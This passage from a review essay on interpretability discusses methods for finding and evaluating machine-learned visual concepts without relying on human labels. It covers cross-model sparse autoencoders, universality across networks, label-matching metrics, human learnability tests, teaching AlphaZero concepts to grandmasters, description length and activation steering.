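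SPARC scored 0.80 out of 1 on a measure of how well units' concepts match across models, compared with 0.22 for USAE. Of SPARC's 8,192 units, 84.4% were active for all three of its inputs (DINO and CLIP's image and text encoders), and the rest were active for none. When units were selected separately for each input, 48.8% were active for only two of the three. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues present this consistency as a benefit of SPARC's design, and it does help anyone who needs a common index. But it can't be evidence that DINO and CLIP already had the same concepts, because SPARC's selection rule ensures that they use the same units.

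SPARC also trains each model's code to rebuild the other models' embeddings. This is more informative because it can fail. If a code from DINO can rebuild CLIP's embedding of a new image, the two models' embeddings must contain some of the same information. A shared unit may still stand for a different concept in each model. If sand and sea nearly always appear together, one unit could be decoded as the "sand" direction in DINO and the "seaside" direction in CLIP, with little error in either.

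A control could train SPARC on mismatched pairs, such as DINO's embedding of a beach with CLIP's embedding of a kitchen. The selection rule would still activate the same units in both models, so it would account for any overlap that remained. Any increase in overlap with correctly matched pairs would come from the models.

USAE and SPARC still have separate atoms for each model. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted a single set of atoms. Their method first converts all embeddings to the same length with fixed random projections, and one encoder turns them into sparse codes. A trained gate then sends each unit mainly to a shared dictionary $D^{\text{sh}}$ or to a private dictionary $D_i^{\text{pr}}$ for model $i$, so that the embedding becomes

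$$a_i \approx z_i^{\text{sh}} D^{\text{sh}} + z_i^{\text{pr}} D_i^{\text{pr}}.$$

When the method was trained on DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, the shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variance in the embeddings, and adding the private dictionaries raised this to 60%. A separate sparse autoencoder for each model explained 71%. The 54% shows how much the method could move into a shared dictionary, with some loss of accuracy. It does not show that nine tenths of what the method captures is common to all three models, because the training objective rewards the shared dictionary for rebuilding the embeddings on its own and penalises models for using different shared units on the same image. How the gate divides the units also depends on a setting that Zhu and Luo know no principled way to choose. A large shared dictionary could in principle reach a similar figure by reserving some atoms for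 each model, although the penalty discourages this.

Zhu and Luo compare the 54% with scores of 20% for USAE and 41% for SPARC at rebuilding one model's embeddings from another model's code. This comparison favours their method, because it rebuilds each embedding from the same model's code.

Their retrieval test is better evidence. Given one model's embedding of a photograph, the program searched for the same photograph among another model's embeddings, using only the parts rebuilt from the shared dictionary. It succeeded up to about a hundred times as often as a search that used the projected embeddings directly, though success rates were still low. The projected embeddings are a very weak baseline, since there is no reason to expect different random projections to align. But the photographs were not used for training, so the learned correspondence holds for new images.

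Zhu and Luo also tried the dictionary on CLIP, which they had not used in training. They froze the shared parts and trained only a linear adapter for CLIP's embeddings and a new private dictionary. The shared dictionary explained about half the variance, and the two dictionaries together explained 83%, more than for any of the three original models. The adapter may well be responsible for this improvement, because it can reshape CLIP's embeddings to suit whatever dictionary it is given. Training the same adapter for a frozen dictionary of random atoms would show how much the learned atoms contribute. Also, ViT had learned from labels and SigLIP from captions, so even a truly shared dictionary for these models would not be independent of human language.

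Using brain scans to align networks raises the same issue. AlignedCut, a 2024 method by Huzheng Yang, James Gee and Jianbo Shi, learns to map the features of several networks into a common space that can be used to predict people's fMRI responses, then groups image regions in that space. The groups often look like meaningful objects, although nobody supplies labels for them. But the training rewards keeping visual differences only if they help predict human scans, so it is at least partly responsible for any resemblance between the aligned networks and human vision. The comparison with macaques avoids this problem because the networks and their dimensions were complete before anyone used the recordings.

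Mahner and colleagues also examined nine networks that other researchers had trained further to match human similarity judgements. Universality increased in eight of the nine, and the average rose from 0.203 to 0.258. The networks also became better at predicting the macaque recordings, although that training hadn't included them. This suggests that human judgements contain information about structure that other networks and monkeys share. But because training on human judgements can raise universality, a high score doesn't establish independence from people.

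### The world, the photographs or the training

Networks could agree because the visual world really has certain divisions, because they learned from similar photographs, or because their developers train them in similar ways. Mahner and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing networks that differ mainly in one respect:

| What differed | Networks compared | Effect on universality |
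|---|---|---|
| Design, with the same ImageNet labels | 64 | no significant difference |
| Self-supervised method | 10 | higher for methods that compare altered copies of images, but not significantly |
| Captions, images alone, or both | 9 | lowest with captions alone, but not significantly |
| ImageNet-1K or the larger ImageNet-21K | 12 | no significant difference |
| Training task, with the same design and images | 23 | large and significant; highest for recognising objects and scenes |
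| Photographs of faces, scenes or objects | 4 | 0.056 for faces, 0.086 for scenes, 0.102 to 0.106 for objects |

They conclude that no single factor accounts for universality. The table supports this for network design, but several of the other comparisons are too small to rule out large effects. The average difference between the two groups of self-supervised methods, for example, was nearly twice the typical variation among networks. The last two rows also show that training can matter, since a network that learned only to remove noise from images, or saw only faces, shared far less with the others than most networks did. The four networks in the last row also differ in training set size, so variety of content may not fully explain their results.

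Seven CLIP models trained on different web collections had unusually similar scores. This is weak evidence that the choice of photographs hardly matters, because web collections overlap and reflect the same habits of photography. The curation of training data described earlier makes many encoders even more alike. A better test would compare models trained on truly different images.

Agreement between networks could also arise without any learning. Mahner and colleagues compared the dimensions of 79 network designs with random weights and found an average universality of 0.223, slightly higher than the 0.196 for trained networks. Passing the same photographs through similarly built networks is evidently enough to produce this much agreement. But the untrained networks scored only 0.047 when compared with the trained ones, while random noise scored 0.030, so training replaces one set of shared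 dimensions with another.

Among trained networks, universality correlated with better predictions of the macaque recordings, but among untrained networks the correlation was only 0.06. The human judgements distinguish the two sets less clearly. Universality among untrained networks also correlated with better predictions of people's choices (0.67), although those predictions were barely above chance. A high universality score can therefore count as evidence about the world only when it is compared with scores from untrained networks.

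To test whether shared concepts come from the world or from shared training photographs, one could train networks of the same design on collections with no common source, such as video from a child's head camera, footage from a wild animal's collar and satellite pictures. A second group of networks would share the same training images but learn by different methods. Both groups would then process new images that don't too closely resemble any of the collections. If dimensions recur across the first group about as often as across the second, shared photographs can't be the main cause. Satellite pictures contain no faces or cups, so probably only more general concepts, such as edges, textures and perhaps water, would recur across the first group. Brain recordings from an animal whose eyes evolved separately from ours, such as an octopus, would be a further test, because macaques and people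 may share concepts as much through common ancestry as through seeing the same world.

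## Judging concepts without making human labels the standard

Researchers who look for concepts without labels usually still use labels to score the results. Huang and colleagues want SegDiscover to find concepts that "may or may not appear" in a dataset's labels, but their main scores measure how well its output agrees with those labels. *Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation* (2021) describes one of its evaluations as "fully unsupervised" because training uses no labels, but the scores still come from labelled test images.

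Scoring a method against human labels is circular if the goal is to find concepts that people haven't listed. A method that rediscovered the annotators' list exactly would get a perfect score, and one that also found new concepts would score no higher. Label tests are still worth running, because a method that can't find the sky in holiday photographs probably isn't finding much else. A close match to the labels is some evidence that a method works, but a poor match is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

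### What matching does to a new distinction

Suppose a picture has 100 pixels labeled "person" and 100 labeled "background". A method gets the background right but splits the person into 40 pixels of face and 60 of body. With one-to-one matching, only one of these two concepts can be matched to "person". The body matches better, with an intersection over union of 60/100 = 0.60. With many-to-one matching, both concepts count as "person" and together score 1.00, but a method that never separates faces from bodies also scores 1.00.

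| How the method divides the person | One-to-one | Many-to-one | v-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 face pixels and 60 body pixels | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 40 pixels and 60 pixels, chosen at random | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Every pixel separately | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

One-to-one matching lowers the score because of the distinction, and many-to-one matching ignores it. Neither distinguishes a face from 40 random pixels. *SCIM* (2022) also reports the v-score, which doesn't use matching. It combines the degree to which each concept falls within one class with the degree to which each class falls within one concept. But it still treats the labels as correct, so finding the face lowers the score by a fifth.

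Zadaianchuk, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation with Self-supervised Object-centric Representations*, describe the same problem for a method that puts sitting and standing people in separate clusters. Under one-to-one matching, one of the two clusters scores zero. SegDiscover's separate clusters for faces and skiers lose credit in the same way. Zadaianchuk and colleagues also point out that many-to-one matching automatically gives a perfect score if there are enough clusters, as in the last row of the table. They used both rules, which at least shows readers how much the score depends on the matching rule.

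Many-to-one matching remains common. *Unsupervised Universal Image Segmentation* (2023) defends it as a fair way to compare methods, and *Temporally Consistent Unsupervised Segmentation for Mobile Robot Perception* (2025) uses it because it tolerates overly fine divisions. It is fair when the methods have the same number of concepts, but it can't show whether any of the extra divisions are meaningful.

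Researchers usually set the number of clusters equal to the number of labels. The scenes in *SCIM* contain objects that nobody annotated, so a method shouldn't lose points for finding extra categories. *SCIM* matches clusters to labels only on the annotated part of each scene. This removes a penalty for new concepts but doesn't provide a way to tell good ones from bad ones.

### Names, learning and usefulness

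Having a name, being learnable by people from examples, and being useful to a system are separate properties of a concept. "Sky" has all three. The piece of wall between a vent and a door has no name, but most people could probably learn to point it out. "Taken on a Tuesday" is easy to put into words, but nobody could learn to recognise it from beach photographs, however many they saw. Faint traces of resizing may help a network identify an image's source even though people can't see them.

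In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) measured how easily a visual concept can be learned separately from how well it can be described. They used groups of ImageNet photographs derived from two self-supervised methods, with 3,000 groups per method. SeLa forms its groups during training, while the researchers created MoCo's groups by clustering its embeddings with k-means.

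In the learning test, a participant saw ten photographs from one group and chose which of two new photographs belonged to it. In the naming test, a short written description replaced the ten photographs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in either test. Each group had 20 tests, with three participants per test. These tests are stricter than asking people whether a set of photographs has something in common, which is what the raters of universal dimensions were asked, because the participants' answers could be wrong.

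To compare the groups with ImageNet's labels, Laina and colleagues calculated each group's purity,

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log K},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the labels in the group and $K$ is 1,000, the number of labels. Purity is 1 if every photograph has the same label. It falls slowly, since a group spread evenly over 32 labels still has a purity of about 0.5. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers, with ten groups in each range of purity:

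| Method and purity | Ten examples, random alternative | Ten examples, alternative from the most similar group | Written description, random alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 84.2 |
| SeLa, 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 94.3 |
| SeLa, 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 98.8 |
| MoCo, 0.3–0.4 | 89.8 | 56.8 | 78.3 |
| MoCo, 0.5–0.6 | 96.5 | 62.5 | 96.5 |
| MoCo, 0.9–1.0 | 99.2 | 74.8 | 98.5 |

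Participants could learn many of the machine-made groups almost as easily as 20 of ImageNet's own classes, on which they scored 99.0%. Some of these groups had quite mixed labels, so agreement with labels is a poor guide to whether people can learn a concept. Some groups also reflected distinctions that ImageNet lacks. For example, SeLa separated beach volleyball from indoor volleyball, and close-up portraits of snow leopards from full-body views.

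But a group with mixed labels is not necessarily a new concept. ImageNet has labels for many dog breeds, so a group of dogs would have fairly low purity even though "dog" is a familiar concept. The random alternatives also made the test easy. Someone who had only noticed "people playing sport" would nearly always choose the volleyball picture over a random one.

The results with similar alternatives are much weaker. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, 65% correct means they knew it in only 30% of the tests. They had usually learned roughly what a group was about but not its exact boundary. Laina and colleagues suggest that 3,000 groups divide the photographs too finely, which is plausible. A concept could also have a precise boundary that ten examples are too few to convey.

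The descriptions mostly did slightly worse than the examples, but they did better on SeLa's least pure groups. Some of these groups contained blurred or grainy photographs of all kinds of things, and the words "low quality photo" conveyed that better than ten pictures did. In most ranges, a program's descriptions did nearly as well as people's, so a test like this could cover many more concepts.

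### Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

Chess provides more direct evidence that people can learn a machine concept without being given a name for it. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom have held world championship titles.

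They treated a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's activations. Before AlphaZero moves, it compares possible continuations of the game. If $z_t^+$ is the activation $t$ moves into the continuation it prefers, and $z_t^-$ the activation at the same point in a worse one, the program finds the direction with the smallest total weight such that

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t.$$

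The direction then represents something that the better plan has more of at every step. The researchers also reversed the inequality to find things that a good plan avoids.

Next, they tested whether each concept was useful, without involving people. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the best move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. It improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

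The grandmasters first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
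| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lessons and 47% afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. In the puzzles for one concept, AlphaZero makes quiet moves that prepare an unusual sacrifice much later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards, and described one of the ideas as "not natural". Schut and colleagues try to describe the concept in words but warn that their description may not capture all of it.

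The numbers are small, and the improvement is less certain than the study's standard error suggests. The study reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. The study also had no control group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. To test this, a second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, as the early version of AlphaZero did in its control test.

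Chess also has advantages that images lack. Players apply a chess concept by choosing a move, which can be checked against AlphaZero's choice, and grandmasters have spent years learning patterns from examples. An image version of the experiment could take unnamed atoms from a DINOv2 dictionary and show people photographs with the active patches marked. The participants would then look for the concept in new photographs, including some that strongly activate the most similar other atom but not the one being taught. A control group would learn from random directions instead, because Szegedy and colleagues found that the top images for random directions can also seem to share something.

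### Whether existing words are enough

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will need new words for machine concepts. Calling a unit a "sentiment neuron" because it roughly tracks whether a text is positive encourages researchers to assume that it matches the human idea. A new word would remind them to check where the two differ. The same could apply to a DINOv2 atom that someone has named "rippled light" after looking at a few photographs.

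A useful word also needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around a particular table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies so widely that it conveys little. Hewitt and colleagues add that a person must be able to grasp the concept, perhaps with help. This gives a practical standard for judging discovered concepts without relying on existing labels, although it still depends on people.

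Their experiments used text models. They added a new word to the language model Gemma and trained only the list of numbers that represents the word. One new word stood for responses that Gemma itself rated highly. When they used the word to ask for extremely good responses, Gemma rated the responses 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The word had some effect, but the experiment doesn't show that a person can learn the concept it represents in Gemma.

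One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary words can convey any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true but reply that long descriptions are hard to combine. For example, it would be hard to talk about houseboats if we had to explain what a house is every time. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't show that existing words can't express the concepts. If they couldn't, that would be a stronger reason to distrust tests based on descriptions.

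### Description length

A measure that uses neither labels nor raters is the number of bits needed to store the data with the help of the concepts. Jorma Rissanen proposed this principle, minimum description length, in 1978. For a dictionary, the total is

$$\text{bits for the atoms} + \text{bits for the codes} + \text{bits for the remaining errors},$$

and the best dictionary has the smallest total, with the errors stored to a fixed precision.

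This solves the problem of a dictionary with one atom per data point. Storing a DINOv2 embedding as its own atom saves nothing, because at 16 bits per number it takes 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits. Specifying which eight of 32,000 atoms are active takes about 104 bits. Storing the dictionary adds about one bit per patch when spread over ImageNet's roughly 360 million patches. The weights and errors take additional bits.

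Description length can also correct a bias in sparse autoencoders. With three colours and three shapes, a limit on active atoms favours nine atoms for combinations such as "blue square" over six for the separate colours and shapes. If all combinations are equally common, specifying a colour and a shape takes $\log_2 3 + \log_2 3 \approx 3.17$ bits, the same as specifying one of the nine combinations ($\log_2 9$). The six atoms take less space to store, so their total description length is shorter.

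But when two properties usually occur together, combining them into one concept often gives a shorter code. If sand and sea nearly always appeared together, a dictionary could use fewer bits by having one "seaside" atom. Code length also can't distinguish brightness and warmth from rotated versions of them when both follow a bell curve, since either pair takes the same number of bits. And details count only by the number of bits they need. The grain of the sand may need far more bits than a swimmer in trouble, so a code could omit the swimmer with almost no effect on its score.

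### Predicting hidden parts and later frames

Good concepts should also help to predict what isn't visible. One could cover part of a photograph, or stop a video, and predict the concepts in the missing part from those in the visible part. Simple accuracy is a bad score, because a code that gives every patch the same concept makes perfect predictions. A better score is the amount of information that the current concept $c$ provides about the next one, $c'$:

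$$I = H(c') - H(c' \mid c).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the next concept before seeing the current one, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. Both are zero for the constant code.

However, a code that describes nothing in the videos can still get an excellent score. Suppose the collection contains 1,000 videos of equal length, and the code gives each frame the number of its video. The next frame always has the same number, so the score is $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits. A code with 27 concepts such as sky, sand and water can't score more than $\log_2 27 \approx 4.8$ bits, however good its concepts are.

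Testing on new videos would rule out memorised numbers, but not other properties that stay the same from frame to frame, such as a tint from the camera's lens or a logo in the corner. One could subtract whatever can be predicted from a single property that never changes within a video, and score only the rest. This would favour concepts that help to predict events, such as a wave breaking, but it would give less credit to sky, which is a good concept even though it hardly changes.

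### Depth, control and other tasks

A third approach is to freeze the concepts and train a small program to use them for a task, such as estimating how far away each patch is or steering a robot arm. A laser scanner can measure the distances, and the arm can be judged by whether it picks up a cup, so nobody has to label any categories. One can then use the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues to compare the result with chance and with the full embedding, replacing accuracy with a suitable measure of error.

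Their definition uses the best possible decoder, the program that turns concept scores into answers, which in practice is often another neural network. A strong decoder makes the resulting measure nearly meaningless as a test of individual concepts, because it can undo any reversible scrambling of them. Even a weighted sum gives the same answers from a rotated set of concepts, because the decoder can rotate its weights to match. Limiting the decoder to a few concepts at a time would help, because mixtures of concepts would then usually do worse. Training it on very few examples would also help.

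The score still depends on the choice of task. Using many tasks reduces this dependence, but there is no obvious complete list of them. Scoring concepts one at a time can also mislead, because some concepts are informative only together, as the coins are in Yeh and colleagues' example.

### Altering a concept inside a model

One can also change how active a concept is and see what the model does. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the chess study, replaced an activation $z$ with

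$$(1-\alpha)z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\|z\|}{\|v\|}\,v,$$

where $v$ is the concept's direction, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the change. They used known themes from a chess test suite, with 100 positions for each. Amplifying a theme's direction could help AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme, and directions that identified their theme more reliably helped more.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because a concept can be present in an activation without affecting the model's choices. But the method worked best with $\beta = 0.01$, at which the formula subtracts a hundred times as much of the original activation as it adds of the concept. Shrinking the activation might explain part of the improvement, though not the difference between good and poor directions, since the shrinking was the same for both. The experiment also used themes that people had labelled, so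 it tests the procedure and not the new concepts.

A direction in a model's representation can have a large effect on the output without being a natural concept. Suppose an image classifier's last step computes a score $w_k \cdot z$ for each class $k$, where $z$ is the image's representation. The smallest change to $z$ that turns "beach" into "desert" is along $w_{\text{desert}} - w_{\text{beach}}$. That direction would beat any discovered concept on effect size, but it is defined entirely by the classifier's own labels. A more useful test would check whether altering a concept has the same specific effect across many images and tasks, though the result would still apply only to the model tested.

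### Whether a concept that nobody can grasp is any use

A concept might pass several of these tests even though nobody can learn it from thousands of examples. Some researchers would say such a concept has no place in interpretability, because the purpose is for people to understand the model. Hewitt and colleagues lean this way. They point out that a complete map of the connections in the worm *C. elegans* hasn't been enough to understand the animal, and they doubt that a full inventory of a network's parts would do better unless someone chose those parts with human abilities in mind.

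Such concepts may be worth keeping because people can use things they don't understand. If an unnamed atom in a skin-lesion classifier is usually active when the classifier makes mistakes, a hospital could send cases where it is active to a doctor. Engineers could measure how often the classifier is wrong in those cases and what happens when they suppress the atom. Hewitt and colleagues also judge a new word partly by whether people can do something useful with it.

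This approach is weak when conditions change. If the doctor can't tell whether the atom responds to a disease or to a particular camera, a good record at one hospital is little evidence that the warning will work at the next. Someone who understood the concept could predict where the warning would fail, whereas statistics only cover the cases somebody has already tested.

What people can grasp also depends on their expertise and how they are taught. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because they were more likely than beginners to grasp AlphaZero's ideas. A concept that seems impossible to learn may only need better examples or a better teacher. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen once machines can do things that people can't, and they cite AlphaGo and the protein-folding system AlphaFold as early signs. Others expect the gap to close by itself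 as models grow and become more like us.

Concepts that people can't understand can't help explain a decision to a patient, but an accurate account of a model still has to include them. Removing them would make the list of concepts easier to read without making the model simpler. Zhou and colleagues' explanations at least showed how much of a network's score did not come from the labelled concepts.
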